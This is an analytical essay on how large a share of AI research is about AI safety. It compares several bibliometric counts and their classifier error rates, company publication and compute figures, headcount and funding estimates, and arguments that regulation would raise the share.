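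However, a correlation across models doesn't show that any particular paper is safetywashing. If a researcher gets a model to repeat fewer misconceptions without making it better at anything else, that is real progress on safety, even though TruthfulQA scores usually rise with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can control for capability by keeping the model fixed, but say that norms for doing so have been weak in practice and that later work tends to drift away from them. A count based on titles and abstracts can't show whether a given paper controlled for capability.

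Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks rather than papers, and some benchmarks have thousands of users while others have a handful, so the result also doesn't mean that half of all safety papers are really about capability. They left out transparency, which has no well-established benchmarks, so the study doesn't cover interpretability, one of the two properties in the forecast about regulation.

Ren and colleagues add that companies are especially prone to safetywashing when the public or regulators are watching, and that academics may describe capability research as safety research to win grants. They don't measure how often either happens. But if they're right, a law could increase the number of papers labeled as safety research more than it increases actual safety research.

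### What errors do to a small share

Any count that uses a classifier also has a purely statistical problem, which gets worse the rarer safety papers are. The share that the classifier reports is

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

where the false-positive rate is the fraction of papers *not* about safety that the classifier labels as safety anyway.

Suppose that 1 per cent of papers are about safety and that the classifier is very good, with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 papers, 100 are about safety, and the classifier finds 90 of them. It also wrongly labels 99 of the other 9,900 as safety papers. The observed share is 1.9 per cent, almost twice the true share, and more than half of the papers it counts aren't about safety.

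The same errors make growth look slower than it is. If the true share doubled to 2 per cent, the observed share would rise from 1.9 to 2.8 per cent, an increase of about half. The true share is smaller under a frontier definition, so a false-positive rate of 1 per cent could produce far more false positives than real papers. The formula also applies to counts that use a language model as the classifier, such as the one in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*.

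ETO's published test results imply that about 31 per cent of the test papers were about safety, and that its classifier wrongly labelled about 13 per cent of the others as safety papers. At that error rate, it would label about 13 per cent of all AI papers as safety papers even if none were. It labels only 2 or 3 per cent that way, so its false-positive rate on the whole literature can't be much above 3 per cent. The rate is probably lower there because the test set included many papers that were nearly about safety, while most AI papers, such as those on crop disease or machine translation, are easy to rule out.

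Nobody can therefore apply the precision of 73.1 per cent to the whole literature, either. If the observed share is 3 per cent and recall is 80 per cent, the true share is 3.8 per cent with no false positives, 2.5 per cent with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and 1.3 per cent with a rate of 2 per cent. Small changes in the false-positive rate make a large difference to the estimate, and ETO's test wasn't designed to measure that rate.

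Outsiders could better estimate how accurate ETO's safety labels are, because ETO releases them for papers in the open database OpenAlex. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen papers with the safety label would give a decent estimate of precision. Estimating recall would take much more work, because safety papers are so rare among the unlabelled ones that finding enough of them would mean reading thousands.

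All this affects the trend less than the level, provided that the classifier makes the same mistakes every year, which it may not. ETO used the year of publication as one of the clues in its labelling rules. If those rules favoured recent papers, some of the measured growth comes from the classifier. The classifier could also understate the growth. Many of ETO's rules were keyword matches, and Aiken and colleagues warn that keyword searches go stale as vocabulary changes. ETO published its definition in June 2023, so a classifier built around the vocabulary of that time could miss newer safety papers that use different words.

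## The share at the leading conferences since 2019

Conference papers are easier to count than the whole AI literature because organisers publish complete lists of accepted papers, and a language model can read every title and abstract for little money. Two teams counted safety papers this way in 2026. Both used a frontier definition of safety, which should have given a smaller share than ETO's 2 per cent, but both found a much larger one.

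### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, the dataset behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, was released in July 2026. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: frontier safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Since a paper could be in only one class, most work on fairness or on explaining a credit model doesn't count as safety here, though ETO would count it.

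| Year | Safety share | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose slowly to 1 per cent by 2022 and then steeply, nearly tripling between 2023 and 2024. Pooled over all eight years, it is 4.2 per cent, half the latest figure.

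The reported increase since 2019 is roughly 25-fold, but that multiple is unreliable because it starts from nine papers. If the model missed another nine in 2019, the true multiple is half as large. The rise of eight percentage points is much more reliable, since a few missed papers in 2019 would hardly change it.

False positives probably don't explain this rise, although they can make up much of a small share. In 2019 the model put 9 of 2,701 papers in the safety class, so even if all nine were mistakes, it mislabelled about 0.3 per cent of papers that year. The rate may have risen since, because many more papers now deal with chat models and mention alignment or harmful outputs in passing, but it would have to be about 25 times as high to produce the whole 2026 figure. The makers didn't report an error rate, but they published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so anyone can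 look for mistakes.

The figure for 2026 leaves out NeurIPS, because the Tracker's makers finished their count before the conference's decisions were due by 24 September (NeurIPS, *Call For Papers 2026*, 2026). The conference runs from 6 to 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Including it probably won't change the share much. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 main-track papers in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If it accepted the same number in 2026, and between 6 and 10 per cent of them were about safety, the share for the full year would be between 7.6 and 8.8 per cent.

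### A count at ten conferences

Silva and Serena Oduro, who works at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, mainly wanted to know whose harms safety research addresses. They first had to identify the papers about safety.

The sample contains 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025. About three-quarters come from four large AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI). Most of the rest come from three conferences on language processing, and 2.5 per cent come from three on ethics and society.

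Silva and Oduro classified the papers in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted every paper into one of four classes, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when it was unsure. It put 3,172 papers in the safety class. In the second, a later version of the model reread the abstracts of those papers with a much longer prompt and scored whether safety was a side note, one of several equal goals, or the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182 confirmed safety papers, or 3.1 per cent of the total.

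The yearly share of confirmed papers rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 (34 papers) to 1.5 per cent in 2023, 4.0 per cent in 2024 and 6.4 per cent in 2025 (1,282 papers). In 2025, safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

The second stage lowered the share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year. Without it, the share would have been a little over 2 per cent in 2020 and a little over 8 per cent in 2025. The rise in percentage points is about the same either way, but the share grew about 13-fold with the second stage and only three- or fourfold without it.

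### Testing the labels

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by running both stages again on samples of papers with a different model, Google's Gemma 4. In the first stage, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98 per cent of the time. In the second, they agreed 85 per cent of the time, but both models confirmed most of the papers, so they would often have agreed by chance.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

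κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when two raters always agree, and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The first stage had a kappa of 0.89, which is very good. The second had a kappa of only 0.46, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.61. Working backwards from the published figures, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 72 per cent, so

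κ ≈ (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates. Silva and Oduro therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.79. Both are calculated from the same 85 per cent agreement, so the higher score isn't additional evidence that the labels are right.

DeepSeek confirmed 77 per cent of the safety and ethics papers that reached the second stage. Gemma must have confirmed about 90 per cent for kappa to be as low as 0.46. Nearly all the disagreements were therefore over papers that Gemma confirmed and DeepSeek did not, so a count using Gemma's labels would have been higher.

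One of the two authors then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed. In the first stage, the author sided with DeepSeek in 12 of 30 cases. The other 18 were all papers that DeepSeek had kept and the author would have excluded, as one would expect from a stage designed to keep doubtful papers. In the second stage, the author sided with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases. Because the author checked only disagreements, any mistake that both models made would have gone unnoticed.

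The figure of 6.4 per cent for 2025 is therefore approximate. A different judgement about which papers merely mention safety could plausibly change it by a percentage point or more, but couldn't turn the rise since 2020 into a decline.

### Two counts that are not independent

The Tracker and Silva and Oduro's count give nearly the same shares: 1.5 per cent in both for 2023, 4.2 and 4.0 per cent for 2024, and 6.1 and 6.4 per cent for 2025. This agreement is not strong confirmation of the figures.

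The two studies counted many of the same papers, since NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR supply 59 per cent of Silva and Oduro's corpus. The overlap does at least confirm the denominators, because the two totals for these conferences are identical for 2020, 2022 and 2023 and differ by one paper for 2024. They differ by 70 papers for 2025 and by about 300 for 2021, which is too few to matter for the share.

Both teams also used DeepSeek models from the same family and showed them only titles and abstracts. If these models tend to mistake some kind of ordinary machine-learning paper for safety research, both counts will be too high.

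The definitions are also similar. Both teams sort papers into the same four classes, under almost the same names. The Tracker divides safety into 17 subfields, all of which appear in Silva and Oduro's list of 19. The two schemes very probably have a common origin, so the teams did not arrive at their definitions of safety independently.

Gemma's results are better evidence that the total doesn't depend on DeepSeek. With Gemma's labels, the first stage would have kept 12.5 per cent of all papers as safety or ethics, compared with 12.1 per cent with DeepSeek's. But both models were given the same prompts, so this comparison doesn't show whether the total depends on the prompts.

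An earlier count used a different model and a wider definition. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. These included workshop papers and demonstrations, but not the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. They kept papers containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to check whether safety or ethics was the main topic. That left 6,442 papers. They classed a paper as purely safety if it contained only safety keywords, and 2,874 papers did, or 2.8 per cent of the original 102,329. Another 609 contained keywords of both kinds.

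Their definition of safety includes robustness and explainability in general, which would be expected to raise the share, but the share they find is slightly smaller than Silva and Oduro's pooled 3.1 per cent. This is partly because the missing conferences are from 2025, when safety's share was highest, and because the denominator includes many workshop papers.

There is another likely reason. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers to their own corpus. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27 per cent as safety, 31 per cent as reliability and 32 per cent as general machine learning, often because the paper used a phrase such as "safe reinforcement learning" in a different sense. The different definitions explain this. But the reported percentages imply that the matched papers include only about 680 of the 3,172 that Silva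 and Oduro's first stage called safety. Roytburg and Miller's wider definition should have caught most of the papers that fit Silva and Oduro's narrower one, even allowing for the missing conferences and failed matches.

The keyword search probably missed many safety papers. At ICLR, only 613 of 10,599 papers passed it, and Gemini then kept 602 of those. In Roytburg and Miller's own test, the keywords caught 91 per cent of 75 known safety papers, but the test was easy because those papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. Two people also checked 120 of Gemini's decisions and agreed with more than 90 per cent of them, but all of those papers had already passed the keyword search. Roytburg and Miller's count is therefore useful for seeing how a wider definition changes *which* papers qualify, but not very useful for estimating how large the share would be.

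### What the safety papers are about

The two 2026 counts break safety down as follows:

| Subfield | What it covers | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside models | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | Withstanding hostile inputs | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
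| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections around a model | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide what they are aiming at | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
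| Agent foundations | Theory of goal-directed systems | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biorisk | Biological weapons and accidents | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (0.05%) |
| Everything else | Monitoring, policy, systems of several agents and so on | 139 (6%) | 172 (8%) |

Some of the boundaries between categories are arbitrary. The two counts differ a good deal on adversarial robustness and on red-teaming, but the combined share of these categories is 25 per cent of safety papers in both counts. It's often hard to say which of the two a paper belongs to if it attacks a model in order to defend it.

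The subfields that deal most directly with catastrophe are very small. Silva and Oduro find 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biorisk, which is 1.3 per cent of safety papers and 0.04 per cent of all the papers they collected. The Tracker has 101 such papers, or 4.3 per cent of its safety papers. The count depends heavily on the classifier, but both counts are small for a field whose public case rests largely on these risks.

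Researchers in other subfields also do work relevant to catastrophic risks, but each paper is assigned only one primary subfield. A paper on extracting weapons instructions from a chat model, for example, would probably count as red-teaming. Many interpretability researchers hope their methods will eventually reveal whether a model is deceiving people, but a paper about how a small network does addition may not mention this. Neither count covers developers' own reports, where they publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities.

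The mix of safety topics has also changed. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and monitoring fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. The number of agent foundations papers barely changed, from six out of 34 to about eight out of 1,282. Silva and Oduro write that the topic almost disappeared, but they base this on its share, which fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent because the number of other safety papers grew.

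The Tracker's makers describe the early years differently, saying that adversarial robustness was the largest subfield until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Neither version deserves much weight, because with a few dozen safety papers a year, a handful of borderline cases could change which subfield ranked first.

The forecast about regulation covers robustness and interpretability, which is the largest subfield in both counts, but only some work on these two properties counts as frontier safety. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a study of how models represent ideas counts as safety even if the model is a toy. An explanation meant for people affected by a decision counts as ethics, and they found only 31 papers of that kind in six years. An explanation method for a narrow model counts as reliability. Making an image classifier robust also counts as reliability, but making a language model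 robust counts as safety.

If a law led to more papers on explaining loan decisions or recognising road signs, they would add to the total number of papers in these counts but not to the number of safety papers. Testing the forecast with the 8.3 per cent as a baseline would also require counting the reliability and ethics classes.

### Who writes them

The Tracker also looked at who produced and supported the safety papers. It compiled a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, searched the first pages and acknowledgements of about 2,300 papers for those names, and used a language model to check whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement.

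About 600 papers had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had one. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose text could be retrieved did, or 16 per cent. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold over that period, but the number with no link rose from 4 to about 800.

These numbers are lower bounds. The makers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and the search couldn't find organisations that weren't on the list. Correcting for the missed tenth would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 per cent, so most recent safety papers at these conferences seem to come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations.

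The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are credited. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, the top three are MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, with 48 papers; the Montreal research institute Mila, with 46; and Google DeepMind, with 42. If a paper counts for every organisation with at least one co-author on it, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Mila's position in the first ranking is partly an artefact, because the model credited non-profit institutes with leading a paper more readily than it credited companies.

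Authors thank Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. They thank the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

### What the frontier definition leaves out

Silva and Oduro used the frontier definition because they think it is dominant, though they object to that dominance. Large AI developers publish frameworks listing the dangerous capabilities that would make them add safeguards or stop. These mostly concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few of the frameworks set any threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in housing, hiring or the courts, though Silva and Oduro mention NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. The frameworks influence which tests people build, and the tests influence which research gets funded and published, so the risks that companies choose to list can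 shape what an academic field regards as safety.

They connect this to the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representing all humanity. They argue that in this way of thinking, harm to him counts as catastrophe, while harm to Black people counts as bias, however severe it is.

Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. About 94 per cent of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, and about 1 per cent use evidence from human participants.

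Some of this follows from Silva and Oduro's classification rules. The rules assign most work on social bias to the ethics class, so they would by themselves leave little about race in the safety class. Silva and Oduro say so, and add measures that don't depend on the class. Of 254 papers centrally or substantially about race, for example, only 3 have abstracts that describe the harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence, although the 254 include only papers already classified as ethics or safety.

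Their most persuasive examples are cases where safety measures cause harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models less harmful, work badly for speakers of African American English. A safety filter that blocks people because of their dialect isn't working as intended. An engineer in most other fields would call that a safety defect, but these papers were published as ethics research.

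The counts can't show who benefits from a paper. A jailbreak defence can protect Black users without its abstract mentioning them, and the threats covered by the frontier definition would kill people of every race. Those points support the frontier definition, but they don't answer the point about filters or explain why so few of these papers study the catastrophes that are supposed to justify such a narrow definition. Silva and Oduro also trace the safety movement's intellectual roots to eugenics, a historical argument they take from other scholars, which counting abstracts can't confirm or refute.

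The criticism applies to the frontier definition of safety but not to all others. ETO's definition includes unwanted bias, so a count based on it would have treated much of this research as safety. Whatever they are called, the two research communities are quite separate, with 83 per cent of collaborations in Roytburg and Miller's data staying within safety or within ethics.

### How 8 per cent and 2 per cent can both be right

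The estimates look contradictory because they define AI safety differently and count different papers. The Tracker, like Silva and Oduro, uses a narrow definition and counts only papers at leading conferences, while ETO uses a broad definition and counts AI papers of every kind. The narrower definition lowers the share, but restricting the count to leading conferences raises it by more.

| | Leading conferences | All AI publications |
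|---|---|---|
| Frontier definition | 6.1–6.4% in 2025, 8.3% in 2026 | Probably under 1% up to 2024 |
| Broad definition | About 12% in 2025 | About 2% for 2017–2022, about 3% for 2019–2024 |

The 12 per cent comes from *Brainrot*. Silva and Oduro found a similar share, with safety and ethics together making up 12.4 per cent of their papers in 2025. The match is partly coincidence, because their ethics class includes privacy research that ETO would mostly exclude, and the total leaves out their reliability class, which contains robustness and explainability research that ETO would count. With a broad definition, the share is around four to six times as high at the leading conferences as in AI research generally.

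Some of that gap exists because each of ETO's figures is a six-year average, while the conference figures are for single recent years. But the gap between the conferences and the wider literature would still be large if the years matched, because so much of the wider literature is about applying AI.

Nobody has directly counted frontier safety papers across all AI publications, so the figure in the top right-hand cell has to be inferred. The Tracker has 370 safety papers for 2024, and Silva and Oduro have 580. These are 0.14 and 0.22 per cent of the 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counts for that year. Even with the higher count, the share would reach 1 per cent only if another 2,000 frontier safety papers came out in 2024 that none of the ten conferences accepted.

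Safety papers probably make up less than half a per cent of all AI papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known safety papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's language model Claude to pick out those that were clearly about safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers from more than five years. Many are preprints, and the author doubts that most of them are substantive. The database misses work that the starting papers don't lead to, but even twice as many papers would be only 0.4 per cent of the roughly 1.84 million AI papers that ETO's figures imply for 2019 to 2024.

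The claim that frontier safety research makes up "under one per cent" of the whole AI literature is still defensible, at least up to 2024. But the number of safety papers in the Tracker doubled from 2024 to 2025, and if frontier work outside the conferences is growing at a similar rate, its share of all AI publications could pass 1 per cent within a few years. With a broad definition of safety research, the claim is probably already false, though it could still be true because the number of false positives in ETO's data is uncertain.

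The claim that safety makes up under one per cent of papers at the leading conferences has been false since 2023. Even on the frontier definition, safety made up 1.5 per cent of accepted papers that year in both counts. The 2 per cent that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for top venues was therefore a little high for 2023, although it looks too low beside *Brainrot*'s broader count. By 2025, the share was more than six times the one per cent that people still repeat.

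## Safety research inside companies, which paper counts partly miss

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-author many of the safety papers at the leading conferences, but those papers cover only the safety research that the companies wrote up and submitted. Anthropic says in its *Voluntary commitments* that it shares "some of" its findings on emerging risks on its Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science Team blogs, but outsiders can't tell how much of its work appears on neither.

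Companies also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and its results on safety tests. The testing could occupy a whole team for months, but it doesn't show up in a count of conference papers.

Bibliographic databases also miss some company research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the database behind Stanford HAI's publication figures. They had to collect Anthropic's research, and some of OpenAI's, from the companies' websites.

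### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities that do a lot of AI research. They searched for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", and found 9,439 papers on generative AI. They then searched these for 23 safety keywords and had a language model check the results, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, or 12.5 per cent of the total.

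This is close to the 12 per cent that broad definitions give for the leading conferences, but the match doesn't mean much. Strauss and colleagues use an even broader definition than ETO's, with categories for privacy and policy. Their testing category includes performance benchmarking, so they may have counted some papers that are mostly about capability as safety work. Their denominator also leaves out most AI research that isn't about generative models.

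Because many papers have authors at several institutions, the paper also gives adjusted figures, in which each institution gets credit in proportion to its number of authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. After this adjustment, the companies produced 255 safety papers out of 1,527 (16.7 per cent) and the universities 438 out of 3,578 (12.2 per cent). The totals in the paper's table of adjusted figures, 1,272 and 3,140, leave out the safety papers, so dividing 255 by 1,272 overstates the companies' share as 20 per cent.

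Safety therefore makes up a larger share of companies' *published* research than of universities'. This could be because companies do proportionally more safety research, or because they keep more of their other research secret.

Some evidence suggests that companies are becoming more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which accounts for 63 per cent of the adjusted company papers. They cite reporting that DeepMind may be holding research back for competitive reasons, and note that it has also moved from pure research towards building its Gemini products. However, output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't have products to protect in the same way. Some of the fall may therefore be due to problems with the data, for instance if OpenAlex was slow to add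 recent papers.

The companies' safety papers increasingly deal with alignment and testing, and mostly with models that haven't been released yet. Research on ethics and bias now comes mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative-AI papers for words connected with risks that arise in use, such as medical and financial applications, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers contained any of them. Four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderating or filtering a model's inputs or outputs.

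Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of people worried about existential risk. They are probably right that companies have little reason to publish evidence of harm from their own products, since it could be used against them in court. But four papers on filtering don't show that companies neglect it, because companies run filters on their products every day and somebody has to build and test them. Outsiders would struggle to do the same research because the companies hold the usage logs. Paper counts are therefore likely to miss more safety work on released products than on unreleased models.

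Papers also differ widely in influence. The companies' papers averaged 78 citations, and the universities' averaged 22. A single paper can greatly change such figures. Ouyang and colleagues' paper on training language models to follow instructions, written entirely at OpenAI, has about 13,000 citations, but Strauss and colleagues' data include only an earlier version with no citations recorded. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations by almost three-quarters but hardly change its number of papers.

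### Counting what the companies put on their websites

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) tries to measure companies' output more directly by counting what they list on their websites. The count covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to a Google model, Gemini Flash 3, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

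Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke calls the fall at Anthropic the biggest surprise in the data.

But Finke warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index differs from putting a post on a company's front page. OpenAI also seems choosier than Anthropic about what it posts. The confidence intervals overlap, or nearly do, even at the fairly lenient confidence level Finke used. Finke still suggests that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally, which is more than the data can support.

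The fall in safety's share of Anthropic's research may not be real, either. A commenter on a copy of Finke's post pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its alignment blog, which the count had missed. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog. Finke had also suggested that the company's capabilities researchers might have become more vocal while safety's share of the research stayed the same.

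Another commenter made the more basic objection that the companies publish little of their research on making frontier language models more capable. Google DeepMind also does a lot of scientific work that it can publish freely, which makes its safety share look smaller compared with the others'. The commenter thinks it matters more how much of the work on frontier models is about safety, which can't be determined from public documents. That seems right. Safety work can also go unpublished. Finke knows safety researchers at Google DeepMind who say it has become harder to get resources or permission to publish.

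### The same company by papers and by computing power

Companies could measure safety research by the computing power (compute) it uses. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the company's own estimate, and a single large training run could make one week quite different from the next.

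A company can use 6 per cent of its research compute for safety and still publish mostly safety papers. Suppose it runs 100 equally staffed projects in a year, 20 on safety and 80 on capabilities, and each capabilities project uses four times as much compute as a safety project. It publishes papers on 15 of the safety projects but only 10 of the capabilities projects, because competitors could copy the other capabilities work.

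| Measure | Safety | Capabilities | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Compute (one safety project = 1) | 20 | 320 | 6% |
| Published papers | 15 | 10 | 60% |

I chose these numbers to match Anthropic's 6 per cent, and the rest of the example is invented.

 Staff time would give 20 per cent, and none of the three shares is wrong.

Compute is also a biased measure of research effort. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception may use far less compute than a colleague who spends an afternoon training a large model.

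The share also depends on which compute is counted in the total. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Anthropic's 6 per cent excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of all its compute must be lower. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), but that includes running its models for customers, so the cost of the safety work can't be calculated as 6 per cent of it.

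In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. These results depend on assumptions about how much each unit of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. If compute does matter this much, a company could make a large difference to safety without publishing more papers.

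### People and money

McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers do technical AI safety work and about 500 do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

McAleese listed organisations known for safety work and estimated the staff of each, mostly from their websites. A commenter objected that this counts people at AI safety organisations and leaves out many academics who work on safety without using the label, and McAleese agreed. Other errors inflate the estimate, since not everyone at these organisations works on safety and the technical list includes Apart Research twice.

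The technical list counts 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about a seventh of the total. These figures look low, because Anthropic alone mentions a red team, an alignment team and a safeguards team, and the Tracker found 51 safety papers with an Anthropic co-author.

McAleese's technical headcount only doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers in the Tracker rose from 48 to 744. People at safety organisations can't have become that much more productive, so most of the growth probably came from researchers elsewhere. This fits the Tracker's finding that most recent safety papers have no confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder.

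The main philanthropic funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) together gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026.

Both totals are rough, because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another and several of the 2026 figures are guesses. For example, the $350 million estimate for Longview Philanthropy is double its figure for the first half of the year. The totals cover all grants for AI safety, including policy and training, not just research. They leave out what companies and governments spend themselves.

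### Academics working on related problems

Counts of safety organisations may make the field look smaller than it is. Most estimates in 2020 put it at around a hundred people or fewer. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), by a PhD student, argued that these estimates overlooked academics working on related problems such as robustness and transparency.

The author's model starts from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and asks what fraction of their work is relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

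relevant fraction = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Here *C* is the fraction of AI work that is on capabilities, *CS* is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, *S* is the fraction of AI work that is directly on short-term safety, and *SL* is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

Suppose that *C* is 80 per cent, *CS* and *S* are both 5 per cent, and *SL* is 10 per cent. The relevant fraction is then 0.9 per cent, or 810 out of 90,000 academics. The author assumed that adjacent work is 80 per cent less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 162 people, still more than most estimates of the whole field's size at the time.

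The result depends heavily on *SL*, because it multiplies everything else. If *SL* is 1 per cent, the estimate falls from 162 people to 16. The author accepted that if short-term work hardly helps with long-term problems, the academic contribution is close to zero.

Commenters doubted that the discount was large enough. One thought that alignment needs people who are deliberately trying to solve it, and that the dedicated safety community was doing about 70 per cent of the work by value. The author had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, and this commenter named two from the safety community in 2019 alone that seemed more important. Another compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals.

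The comparison is good, but it works better against some kinds of adjacent research than others. A method for finding out what a network has learned could help with alignment even if its inventor only wanted a better image classifier, whereas most zoology would never help a farm animal. The author still considered investment in safety extremely small compared with investment in capabilities.

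## The argument that regulatory demand would raise the share

Companies that develop large AI models have commercial reasons to spend more on capabilities than on safety. One proposed remedy is to make safety research necessary for selling their products. Regulatory demand is the need for new methods that arises when a law requires a property existing methods don't reliably deliver. Economists call it induced innovation when changes in prices, rules or demand redirect research.

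### Who has made the argument

Russell (2023) makes this argument most directly. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, he told a US Senate forum that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as the makers of medicines and aircraft do. Because "safe" is too vague a requirement, he would start by making developers prove that a system won't do plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. Regulators would remove any system that did so from the market. Russell wrote that an "important side-effect" would be that developers did "further research on making AI systems predictable and controllable".

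Russell had said almost the same thing five months earlier, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he also wanted to fine offending developers 10 per cent of their annual revenue, which he said would create "a huge incentive" to design systems that obey the rules. The December statement doesn't mention any earlier rule that led companies to do more research. Russell is probably right that a company would try hard to avoid losing its main product, but it could try in ways other than research.

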